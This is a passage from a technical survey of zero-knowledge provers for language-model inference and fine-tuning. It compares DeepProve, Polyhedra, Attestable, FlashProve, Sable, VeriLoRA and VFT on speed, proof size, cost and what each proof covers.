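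Part of the speed came from Arsenis and colleagues' method for merging the claims that GKR produces about one layer at different random points, which takes less work than the older method. For a layer with 2^n values, the older method merges m claims with work proportional to m · n · 2^n. If the points share k of their n coordinates, the new method reduces this to m · (n − k) · 2^n. With 20 coordinates, 15 of them shared, this is a quarter of the work. The change improved proving time for the forest by 40% to 60%.

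Tools for Humanity, which develops the iris-scanning identity system World ID, has acquired Modulus Labs, as Biometric Update reported in *Firm using cryptography to keep AI accountable joins World via TFH acquisition*. In January 2026, Worldcoin still listed documentation for Remainder on its code page.

### EZKL and Giza

EZKL kept Halo2 and made it easier to use. A developer exports a model from PyTorch or TensorFlow to an ONNX file and supplies sample inputs. EZKL then generates the circuit. The proof can hide either the customer's data, if the model is public, or the model's weights.

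Inference Labs' *Benchmarks* lists reasons for choosing EZKL, including its open-source Apache 2.0 licence and its ability to verify proofs in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain), where Halo2's small proofs are an advantage. But the models also have to be small. Inference Labs tested EZKL on nanoGPT using a cloud machine with 28 processor cores and 448 GB of memory. EZKL's own figure for nanoGPT was 237 seconds, which the developers of Jolt Atlas used for comparison. GPT-2 has about 500 times as many parameters as the version of nanoGPT in that comparison.

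Giza started with STARKs. Its Orion library ran ONNX models as programs in Cairo, the language StarkWare designed for provable computation. Its later framework, LuminAIR, used StarkWare's S-two prover. By 2025, Giza's main product was software agents that move customers' cryptocurrency between lending services.

### Proving a whole reply at once

Lagrange Labs launched its prover, DeepProve, in March 2025. Much of the code came from blockchain work. Gailly and colleagues say on DeepProve's code page that they reused the sumcheck and GKR implementation from Ceno, a zkVM from the rollup company Scroll. DeepProve also uses the GKR version of LogUp for lookups and HyperKZG for commitments.

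The developers added a more efficient way to prove a complete reply. A prover such as zkGPT proves a single pass, which yields one new token. To prove a reply this way, a company would need a separate proof for each token, covering the prompt and the reply so far. For a 64-token prompt and a 512-token reply, the proofs would cover 64 tokens, then 65, and so on up to 575, or about 164,000 tokens in total.

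Ordinary inference software avoids this repetition by storing the attention keys and values for earlier tokens and reading them back at each step. A circuit that did the same would need memory checks like a zkVM's.

Gailly and colleagues avoid both problems by proving that the finished reply is correct, without following the steps that generated it. Suppose the prompt is "The sky" and the reply is "is blue today", with one token per word. The prover makes a single pass over "The sky is blue", which gives a prediction after every word:

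1. The prediction after "The" doesn't matter, because the customer wrote the next word.
2. The prediction after "sky" must be "is".
3. The prediction after "is" must be "blue".
4. The prediction after "blue" must be "today".

If the company had changed "blue" to "green", the third check would fail. A single pass is enough because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens can't affect earlier predictions.

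With this method, the 512-token reply needs one pass over 575 tokens. Handling the tokens together also restores the advantage that Thaler's matrix protocol loses on single tokens.

The proof's last step is choosing the highest-scoring token at each position, so it suits a model that always picks that token. Many services instead sample at random from the likely tokens. Solberg's prover, Sable, covers both sampling and the rule for when a reply ends. Without a check on that rule, a company could cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof.

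Other developers have adopted whole-sequence proving. Xia and colleagues report that zkAgent takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 with 512 tokens, compared with 0.34 for DeepProve at its fastest. The two figures come from different servers.

### DeepProve's speed

Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

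The code page lists lower rates. On a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory, proving a 512-token sequence took 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 and 19 minutes for Gemma 3, or 67 and 27 tokens per minute. The rates differ partly because 174 and 86 are peaks on the faster of two machines. For 512 tokens of Gemma 3 on a 24-core server, the developers report 64 tokens per minute.

Xia and colleagues repeated that last test with 24 threads on their own server and measured 57.1 tokens per minute. This is 11% below the reported rate, which is close for a different machine.

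Neither rate appears to include the time to build the witness. DeepProve runs the quantized model and records its intermediate values before starting its proving timer. In the rerun, this step took 67% of the total 1,615 seconds. Including it reduces the rate from 57 tokens per minute to 19.

Xia and colleagues also ran Gemma 3 on a server with an 80 GB A100:

| Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Total time | Proof size | Main memory |
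|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 270 s | 12.7 MB | 60 GB |
| 64 | 32 | 352 s | 14.0 MB | 72 GB |
| 64 | 128 | 519 s | 15.3 MB | 96 GB |
| 256 | 0 | 509 s | 15.3 MB | 95 GB |
| 64 | 512 | 1,319 s | 18.1 MB | 254 GB |
| 256 | 512 | 1,465 s | 18.1 MB | 254 GB |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 260 GB |

DeepProve took about as much time and memory for a sequence of 576 tokens as for one of 1,024, and about as much for 192 tokens as for 256. This is probably because it pads each sequence to the next power of two, since sumcheck halves its tables in every round. The speed per token therefore depends heavily on where the length falls between two powers of two.

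These runs also show that proving a generated token takes little more work than proving a prompt token, as expected with whole-sequence proving. But short replies take longer to prove per token. With a 64-token prompt, DeepProve proved about 23 generated tokens per minute for a 512-token reply and only 5 for a 32-token reply.

The GPU didn't clearly speed up the proof itself. Excluding witness generation, the GPU run with 1,024 tokens proved about 50 tokens per minute, slightly fewer than the CPU test with 512. Generating the witness took about 50 seconds in the GPU run, compared with 18 minutes in the CPU test, although the 24-thread limit may have slowed the CPU test.

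DeepProve also needs a one-time setup for each model before it can prove anything. This setup took 295 to 460 seconds, longer than the 64-token proof. On a 40 GB A100, DeepProve could not finish committing to the model because Gemma 3's large vocabulary needs a large table of weights.

### Larger models and the speed claims

The code page lists Llama 2 as a working model alongside GPT-2 and Gemma 3, but Xia and colleagues couldn't run the 7-billion-parameter version in any configuration they tried. Some attempts failed to allocate memory, and others hit an error while working out tensor shapes. That error also occurred without a GPU. When the code came out in June 2026, *DeepProve is open source* (nikkolasg, 2026) described Llama 2 support as "not optimized". Solberg's prover has since handled models more than 100 times the size of this Gemma 3.

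Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier work, but the comparison depends on how tokens are counted. The code page lists zkGPT's rate as about 0.05 tokens per second, which counts its 21.8-second proof as one token. That proof apparently covered 32 tokens of context. If all 32 are counted, zkGPT's rate is 88 tokens per minute on a 16-core server, about half of DeepProve's peak rate.

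The first count is more relevant to a company proving whole replies, because zkGPT would have to prove the context again for each new token. But the second count suggests that most of DeepProve's advantage comes from proving the sequence in one pass, which other sumcheck provers could also do, rather than from faster cryptography.

Anyone can download and test DeepProve, but its licence may limit commercial use. The core proving code is under a custom "Lagrange License", while the rest uses standard open-source licences, according to SourcePulse's *deep-prove by Lagrange-Labs*.

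### Polyhedra and Inference Labs

Polyhedra, a company that first made proofs for transferring assets between blockchains, developed Expander, the GKR prover that Xia and colleagues used to compare commitment schemes. The company's compiler, zkPyTorch, turns PyTorch models into circuits. The zkPyTorch preprint reports proving times of 2.2 seconds per image for the image classifier VGG-16 and 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, each on one processor core. As noze points out, the preprint doesn't describe the experimental setup. If every token took 150 seconds, proving a 1,000-token reply would take over 41 hours on one core.

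Polyhedra's Llama figure of 150 seconds per token is surprisingly fast for a single core. One token takes about 8 billion multiply-adds, so the rate is about 53 million per second. DeepProve's peak rate for GPT-2 is about 360 million per second on a whole server. Expander can use a 31-bit field, which could explain some of Polyhedra's per-core advantage. Without a description of the test, outsiders can't tell which processor Polyhedra used, how long the input was, or whether the time includes commitments.

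Polyhedra later applied zkPyTorch to Gemma 3. Its *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes batch proofs that cover several generated tokens at once, which avoids some of the repetition that DeepProve also avoids. The paper gives no proving times, hardware or proof sizes, so it adds little evidence about speed. Expander is open source, so outsiders can test it.

Inference Labs had contributed to EZKL, a Halo2 tool, but built its own toolkit, JSTprove, on Expander. Expander uses GKR, the approach that Modulus Labs had also chosen after its benchmark. According to SourcePulse's *JSTprove by inference-labs-inc*, JSTprove quantizes an ONNX model, turns it into a circuit with Polyhedra's compiler, and proves the circuit with Expander. JSTprove's code is public.

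### The results side by side

| Company | Proof system | Computation | Proving time | Hardware | Proof size | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus Labs | GKR, Ligero | 128 decision trees on 128 inputs | Under 54 s | – | – | Public documentation |
| EZKL | Halo2 | nanoGPT, about 250,000 parameters | 237 s | – | – | Public code |
| Lagrange Labs | GKR, LogUp, HyperKZG | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 7.6 min | 24-core server | 10.7 MiB | Public code, custom licence for the core |
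| Lagrange Labs | GKR, LogUp, HyperKZG | Gemma 3 270M, 512 tokens | 19 min | 24-core server | 27 MiB | Same code, rerun by Xia and colleagues |
| Polyhedra | GKR | VGG-16, one image | 2.2 s | One core | – | Expander is open source |
| Polyhedra | GKR | Llama-3 8B, one token | 150 s | One core | – | Expander is open source |

These figures can't show which prover is fastest, because the companies measured them on different models and hardware and may not all have counted the same steps. As DeepProve's timer shows, leaving witness generation out of the measured time can make a prover look three times as fast. The time to prove a single token is also a poor basis for estimating the time to prove a long reply.

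### Customers and demonstrations

Lagrange Labs has announced the most links with large companies, but has announced no purchases by them. It is a registered supplier to the defence company Lockheed Martin, which makes it eligible to sell to Lockheed. It has the same status at Raytheon, according to Defense and Munitions. It has also joined Oracle's partner network, a programme for companies that build on Oracle's cloud.

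Its work with Anduril, another defence company, was a demonstration. Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment* describes connecting DeepProve to Anduril's developer software. AI models assessed a possible threat, chose whether to evade, intercept or watch it, and set a course. DeepProve produced proofs that the authorized models had made these decisions. The announcement doesn't give the size of the models or the proving times, and doesn't say that anyone uses the system in the field.

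Proof counts are also weak evidence of paying customers. In its June 2026 announcement, Lagrange Labs (2026) reported more than 12 million proofs and more than 3 million verified AI inferences over the previous year. According to the same announcement, more than 500,000 people generated 3.7 million verified inferences in a public demonstration called Turing Roulette, which alone could account for the inference total. In the Lockheed announcement, however, Lagrange Labs attributed over 11 million proofs to "production defense environments".

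Lagrange Labs has a way to charge for proofs, but it depends on a token. According to the company's *Lagrange’s DeepProve* (2025), customers can pay in ether, the dollar-linked coin USDC or the company's own token, LA, but the machines that make the proofs always receive LA. Each year the network also creates new tokens equal to 4% of the supply and gives them to these machines, so that customers pay only part of the cost. Customer fees would therefore not show that customers were willing to pay the full price of a proof.

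The strongest sign of demand outside token trading comes from Modulus Labs. The start-up had worked with Tools for Humanity since spring 2023 and built provers for that company's machine learning, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Modulus Labs Joins World Contributor Tools for Humanity* (2024). The whole Modulus team then joined Tools for Humanity.

World ID has a practical use for such proofs. It converts a picture of a person's iris into a code that shows whether they have already registered. Tools for Humanity has developed an upgrade that lets people keep this biometric data on their own phones, and Least Authority audited it in *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025). If a phone computes the code, a proof can show that it used the right model without revealing the picture. It is unclear whether the upgrade uses Remainder. The purpose here is to verify identity, but this use still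 has ties to the blockchain market because World issues its own token.

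## Proofs for models of 30 to 400 billion parameters

Between August and November 2026, developers announced three provers for models at least 100 times the size of the Gemma 3 model that DeepProve handled. The start-up Attestable reported proofs of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Anthropic released FlashProve, with tests on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, released Sable, with proofs of three Qwen models. Each prover runs on one GPU, and their best speeds, adjusted for model size, are within about 30% of each other. The proofs differ much more in what they cover, since a Sable proof covers a complete reply and a FlashProve proof covers one token by default.

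### Attestable

Attestable, which launched with a $20 million seed round, has published the least about its prover. It reports that one Nvidia H100 proves Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on a single sequence of 16,384 tokens, which takes about five minutes. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take less than a second to check. DeepProve's proof was 18.1 MB for 1,024 tokens of a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters. If Attestable's figures hold up, its proofs would be unusually practical, and a customer could check every reply on a laptop.

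According to noze, Attestable labels the benchmarks alpha, and on 12 August third parties could not rerun them with what was public. The size of a proof is hard to interpret without knowing the proof system. A hash-based proof opens the committed data at random positions, and halving the number of positions roughly halves both the size of the openings and the bits of security they provide. It is also unclear whether the timing includes building the witness, which took two-thirds of the total time when Xia and colleagues reran DeepProve on a CPU.

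Attestable's rate is about 8,000 times that of Polyhedra, which reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. But Polyhedra used one processor core and a different model, and noze warns that the ratio does not measure progress.

### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL and MIT. Two authors also list affiliations with blockchain companies, one from EPFL with StarkWare and one from Anthropic's STEM fellowship with Succinct. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) places FlashProve's proofs in the same hash-based family as those of Starknet, StarkWare's rollup. The code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence and includes a slow reference verifier that is part of the protocol's machine-checked security proofs.

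A provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes for Maverick. Each customer needs a one-time download of about 6.5 MB for this commitment. The provider then answers requests as usual and proves the answers afterwards. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and still takes 17 seconds on 24 threads, presumably because most steps of the check depend on earlier ones.

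The default proof covers one pass over a window of at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and shows only that a particular token is the model's highest-scoring choice to follow that window. The same pass predicts the next token at every earlier position, but the proof doesn't compare those predictions with the reply.

Solberg describes an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion than having the highest score. This can accept tokens that an honest provider sampled at random, but it also gives a dishonest provider more tokens to choose from. FlashProve doesn't check the sampling itself or where a reply ends, so a provider can cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof.

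### Experts, batches and streamed weights

Maverick is a mixture of experts. In some of its layers, the feed-forward part contains 128 blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Every token also passes through one shared block. A token therefore uses only 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion parameters. FlashProve proves only the multiplications that the model performed, so the proving work per token scales with the number of these active parameters.

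Each batch also has a large fixed cost, which is visible in the speeds that Razzaq lists. The times here follow from those speeds:

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time per batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The first two rows fit a formula of 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. For 64 requests the formula gives 503 seconds, within about 5% of the actual time.

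The fixed cost probably comes from handling the weights. A single 1,024-token request sends an average of only eight tokens to each expert, so the prover has to load and process nearly all the experts' weights for very little work on each. In a batch of 24 requests, the average rises to 192 tokens. Batches of 64 would save another 10% of the GPU time per request, but they are unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

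The provider can use large batches because it proves requests after answering them. By then it knows every token, so the prover can process all the tokens together, as a model does with a prompt. The customer gets the reply at normal speed, then waits nearly four minutes for the proof, plus the time the provider takes to collect a batch.

Even in 4-bit form, Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB, far more than fits on one H100. The prover streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The machine needs about 290 GB of main memory but only one GPU, while the ordinary serving setup Anthropic used for comparison had eight.

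### FlashProve's overhead

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model in FP8 with vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. These ratios imply that each serving GPU processed roughly 8,000 to 10,500 tokens per second. Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which the model processes many tokens at once. Generating tokens one at a time uses a GPU less efficiently, so the overhead relative to generation would be lower.

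If proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as reading the prompts, a company with 1,000 GPUs reading prompts at full speed would need another 72,000 to prove everything. Proving a random 1% of requests would take 720 GPUs, and proving 0.1% would take 72. Some of the uses that Anthropic proposes could work with such samples. For example, a laboratory could look for signs that someone has tampered with its servers, or a regulator could check that a company serves only approved models. Someone other than the provider would have to choose the sample, after the provider had answered the requests.

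The weight commitment also limits how many requests a company can prove. It allows at most 688,127 batches, which is about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch but only 688,127 if the company proves each request separately.

One GPU would need 4.8 years to prove 16.5 million requests. A thousand GPUs would need 42 hours, but they would keep up with the traffic of only 14 serving GPUs at full prefill speed. A large service that proved every request would therefore have to renew its commitment very often.

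### What a Sable proof covers

A Sable proof covers a whole reply. Its statement includes the weight commitment, the prompt, every generated token, a decoding policy and a nonce, which is a random number from the customer. The policy sets the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply.

At a temperature of zero, the proof shows that every generated token had the highest score. At higher temperatures, it shows that the company sampled each token correctly. To sample a token, Sable gives the highest-scoring token a weight of 4,096 and the others proportionally smaller whole-number weights. It then multiplies the total weight by a random fraction, rounds down, and picks the token whose range in the running total of weights contains the result.

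Suppose three tokens have weights 4, 3 and 1. The first token gets the numbers 0 to 3, the second 4 to 6, and the third 7. A random fraction of 0.7 gives 0.7 · 8 = 5.6, which rounds down to 5, so the model must choose the second token. If a token has less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability, its weight rounds to zero and the model can never choose it.

The random fractions come from a hash of the customer's nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy, so the company can't try several random numbers and keep the reply it likes best. It could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a nonce that suits it, and Solberg suggests that customers count refusals to detect this.

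The proof also shows that a reply ended for a valid reason. The last token must either be a stop token or bring the reply to its maximum length, and no earlier token may be a stop token.

The customer has to see the model's entire input, including any system prompt (the instructions the company adds before the customer's text). If the company hides part of it, the proof is for a different sequence from the one the customer has, and the customer's verifier rejects it. Many commercial services keep their system prompts secret, so they would have to publish them or extend the protocol.

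### Sable's speed

Solberg timed Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000:

| Model | Sequences | Proving time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | One of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Four of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | One of 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One of 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 48 |

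The second and third rows have the same number of tokens, but the single long sequence has four times as many attention scores. If attention time is proportional to the number of scores, the extra 145 seconds are three-quarters of the long sequence's attention time. Attention then takes 193 of the 398 seconds, which agrees with Solberg's estimate of about half.

Proving four sequences together is faster than proving them separately, which would take 370 seconds. But the verifier needs all the prompts and replies, and the proof reveals some intermediate values from every sequence. A company therefore can't combine different customers' requests in one proof for each customer to check, although an auditor with access to all the requests could check such a proof.

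Qwen3-32B takes 32% longer to prove than Qwen2.5-32B, although the two have almost the same number of weights. Qwen3-32B requires more lookups because it has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40, which means 60% more attention scores, and because it also normalizes the queries and keys.

Some of Sable's speed comes from keeping the GPU busy. A proof uses about a million random challenges, each a hash of earlier messages, and the prover can't continue until it has the next one. Sable computes the hashes on the GPU to avoid waiting for the CPU. It also records the GPU operations for one middle layer and replays them for the other middle layers, since they have the same shapes.

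### Proving a mixture of experts in Sable

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts in which each token uses 8 of 128 experts per layer. A dishonest company could save work by running fewer experts or sending tokens to the wrong ones, so the proof has to cover the routing too. For each token, Sable proves that:

1. the router calculated a score for every expert correctly;
2. the chosen experts have the eight highest scores, with ties going to the lower-numbered expert;
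3. the eight scores, after a softmax, give the right share to each expert;
4. each expert computed its output from its own committed weights;
5. the results, which start out with different scales, add up correctly on a common scale.

A token in this model uses about 3.3 billion parameters, roughly a tenth as many as in Qwen2.5-32B, but the proof takes only 8% less time. One reason is that attention shrinks much less than the feed-forward layers and still has about 60% as many scores. The other is probably that the work of handling each expert's weights is spread over fewer tokens, the same problem that slows FlashProve on single requests. Each expert receives an average of 256 of the 4,096 tokens, while a dense model uses every weight for all 4,096.

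### Cost and security of a Sable proof

Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices, or about $15.60 per million tokens. Phala's product page *Google* (2026) lists Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size, at $0.46 per million tokens for output and $0.15 for input. A proof would therefore cost about 34 times the retail price of the tokens if they were all output, and about 100 times if they were all input. That might be acceptable for a legal dispute or an occasional audit, but not for everyday chat.

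For the three models, proofs range from 106 to 477 MiB and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so Sable is limited to models with public weights or to verifiers who may see the weights. Solberg plans to add outer proofs that would hide the weights and reduce proof size.

The interactive form of the proof has a soundness error of 2^-103 per attempt. This figure includes a 30-bit proof of work, in which the prover must find a number whose hash meets a condition met by only about one number in a billion. The search takes an honest prover little time, but a dishonest prover would have to repeat it to get each new set of random positions for the verifier to check.

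### Speed per active parameter

The models differ in size, so tokens per second is a poor basis for comparing the provers. Proving time per token, divided by the number of active parameters, is a fairer measure.

| Prover | Model | Sequences | GPU | Time per token per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One of 16K tokens | H100 | 0.61 ms |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 0.56 ms |
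| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 3.6 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.71 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Four of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48 ms |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One of 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.76 ms |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 6.3 ms |

This measure still favours short sequences. Attention adds little work in FlashProve's very short windows, but it takes about half of Sable's time at 16,384 tokens. The measure also understates Attestable's result, unless Gemma 4 does less attention work than Qwen. Gemma 3 limits attention to nearby tokens in five of every six layers. If Gemma 4 does the same, most of its layers have far fewer attention scores to prove.

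The GPUs also differ, since an RTX PRO 6000 can do more integer arithmetic per second than an H100 but has slower memory. Unlike Sable, FlashProve also hides the weights, so it does more in a similar amount of time. FlashProve's lead is largest on mixtures of experts, where Solberg finds that Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter and token.

The published overheads rank the two systems in the opposite order, mainly because FlashProve's is measured against a faster baseline. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, compared with 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. Sable's figures imply that its baseline, Solberg's serving software, performs about 60 to 70 trillion multiply-adds per second, while FlashProve's baseline, the vLLM setup, performs about 130 to 170 trillion per GPU.

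### One token or a whole reply

The provers' per-token speeds count every token in the sequence, including the prompt, so they also don't distinguish reading a token from checking it.

| | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 16K tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | – | One by default, or all by a looser rule | Every generated token |
| Checks sampling | – | No | Yes |
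| Checks where the reply ends | – | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | No published analysis | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 18.78 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check | Under 1 s | 17–21 s | 19–56 s |
| Code | Not public in August 2026 | Public | Public |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of about 3,100, Sable checks the whole reply in 92.5 seconds, or 0.03 seconds per generated token. FlashProve's default proof takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time and checks only one token. A 500-token reply would take 500 of these proofs, totaling 77 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of data. FlashProve's optional setting needs only one proof if the prompt and reply fit within 1,024 tokens, so it is more realistic for replies, despite its looser rule.

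A single-token proof is more useful for an audit. If a company has secretly replaced its model, the replacement will often choose a different token, and an auditor can test for this at a few random positions. A company that switches models for only a few requests would be harder to catch.

Song's FlashProve-Next proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation to reduce the work of proving, but Song has not yet shown a reduction on a large model. A proof with 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds on one GPU. The proof was only 8 MiB, but Song lists the zero-knowledge argument for this version as unfinished. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only one of the system's six kinds of statement, in 1.49 seconds and with the sampled weights public.

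### Blockchain parts and new parts

Attestable has not published enough to show which tools it reused. FlashProve and Sable rely heavily on the hash-based proof systems that blockchain companies developed, and combine them with parts designed for language models.

| Part | FlashProve | Sable | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 64-bit Goldilocks prime | 31-bit KoalaBear prime | Reused from STARK provers |
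| Encoding | Reed–Solomon code | Reed–Solomon code | Reused from STARK provers |
| Commitment | Merkle trees, with randomness to hide weights over many proofs | Merkle trees, with one opening for tensors of different sizes | Adapted |
| Non-linear functions | Tables | LogUp, in chunks | Lookups from blockchains, with new chunking in Sable |
| Statement | Next token of an integer model | Complete reply of an integer model | New |
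| Memory | Weights streamed by layer | Each layer's witness recomputed when needed | Borrowed from large-model engineering |

Like Sable, FlashProve uses no elliptic curves, so hardware for multi-scalar multiplication would not help it. It also uses an ordinary hash function, BLAKE2b. Its 64-bit prime leaves far more room for sums and lookups than Sable's 31-bit prime, but makes arithmetic slower.

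## Proving training and fine-tuning

An inference proof covers one pass through a model with fixed weights. Each training step passes data through the model, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and updates the weights. Large runs repeat this hundreds of thousands of times on thousands of GPUs. Existing provers can handle single fine-tuning steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have proved a complete training run of a large language model, and the most detailed plan for doing so would prove only a random sample of the steps.

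### From a forward pass to a training step

Suppose the neuron y = 3x + 2 should output 24 for x = 7. It outputs 23, so its error is −1. The trainer computes a gradient for the weight 3 and the constant 2, which measures how fast the squared error changes with each. The gradient is 2 · (−1) · 7 = −14 for the weight and 2 · (−1) = −2 for the constant. The trainer then multiplies each gradient by a small learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding number. With a rate of 0.001, the weight becomes 3.014 and the constant becomes 2.002, which raises the output to 23.1.

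A backward pass computes the gradients layer by layer, starting from the output. For a layer that multiplies activations A by weights W, this takes two more matrix products, one with the transpose of W to get the gradient for the previous layer and one with the transpose of A to get the gradient for W. Thaler's matrix protocol can prove both without changes, because transposing a matrix only swaps the row and column coordinates of the random point. Activation functions need extra lookup tables for their derivatives, but the lookup argument stays the same.

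Training also needs more precise numbers than inference. If the neuron stored its weights in steps of 1/128, the change of 0.002 would round to zero and the constant would stay at 2.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, adds further work. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient g and of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

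v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each trainable weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. At each step it changes the weight by roughly the learning rate times m/√v, so the prover has to prove a square root and a division for every trainable weight. The weight, m and v all change at every step, so the prover also has to commit to their new values each time. For full training of a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 21 billion new numbers per step.

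### Proofs of single steps

The first provers for neural-network training handled small image classifiers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes zkDL, which flattens the training of a convolutional network into a single circuit and handles tens of millions of parameters. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

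For language models, developers have concentrated on LoRA because it leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA adds the product BA to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. These two small matrices, called adapters, have 65,536 entries in total, 256 times fewer than W. The prover can reuse its commitment to W and recommit only to the adapters. It still has to prove the forward pass through the whole model and the backward pass through every layer above the lowest adapter.

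VeriLoRA was the first prover for LoRA on large models. Liao and colleagues added adapters only to the matrix in each layer that computes the attention values. They adapted zkLLM's lookup argument to cover the gradients of softmax and of the feed-forward activation. Proving a step on one training example, including the commitments, took 278 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. At these speeds, proving 10,000 steps on one GPU would take 32 days for the smaller model and 93 days for the larger one.

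Xia and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper, timed VeriLoRA's prover again on a 7-billion-parameter model. With 64 tokens, proving took 5,000 times as long as a plain training step, and with 2,048 tokens it took 11,100 times as long. Verification took 12 to 40 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds in the original tests.

The ratio of 11,100 is probably too high for a complete step. It implies that a step without a proof takes 23 milliseconds, but an A100 takes nearly 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, even at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. The baseline may cover only one layer. If the proof covers the whole model, the overhead at 2,048 tokens is probably below 1,500, which would fit the figure of about 1,000 that Xia and colleagues also give for VeriLoRA.

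### Joining thousands of steps

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each fine-tuning step. To check a whole run, a verifier also needs to know that each step started from the weights the previous one produced.

Blockchain developers face the same problem with blocks, because each block starts from the balances left by the previous one. They solve it with recursion. Let h₀ be a hash of the model before training, h₁ a hash after one step and h₂ a hash after two. One proof shows that a valid step leads from h₀ to h₁, and another that a valid step leads from h₁ to h₂. A third circuit checks both proofs and that the middle hashes match, and produces a single proof that two valid steps lead from h₀ to h₂. Merging pairs reduces 10,000 single-step proofs to one in 14 rounds. Folding reduces the computation needed for merging by accumulating the claims and leaving most of the checking until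 the end.

Training needs no new kind of recursion, because a training step is just another change from one state to the next. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, a prover for LoRA with AdamW that uses this recursion. On a server with two to four GPUs, proving one step with 2,048-token sequences took 16.8 seconds for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank-16 adapters, where rank is the number of columns in LoRA's matrix B.

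Merging 10,000 of these proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Proving the steps one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take 47 hours, so merging adds about 0.3% to the proving time. It also shrinks the proofs from 2.2 GB to 2.6 MB and cuts the time to check them from 76 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

VFT also covers the choice of training data. The trainer commits to the dataset as a Merkle tree before training. In the public mode, a shared random seed determines which examples go into each batch, so anyone can recompute the selection. In the private mode, the trainer proves that every example it used belongs to the tree without revealing which ones they were, which adds about 6% to the proving time. The circuit can enforce quotas, such as a 5% limit on medical examples.

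VFT's speed calls for caution. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, and Akgül and colleagues give a batch size of 64 sequences. If each proof covered a full batch of 2,048-token sequences, VFT would prove about 7,800 tokens per second. That is 120 times the best rate of Solberg's prover, which handles a 32-billion-parameter model but has no backward pass to prove. Either VFT's model was small or each proof covers much less than a full batch. The stated 10,000 steps per pass over the data also don't match the batch size, since 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make 3,125 steps.

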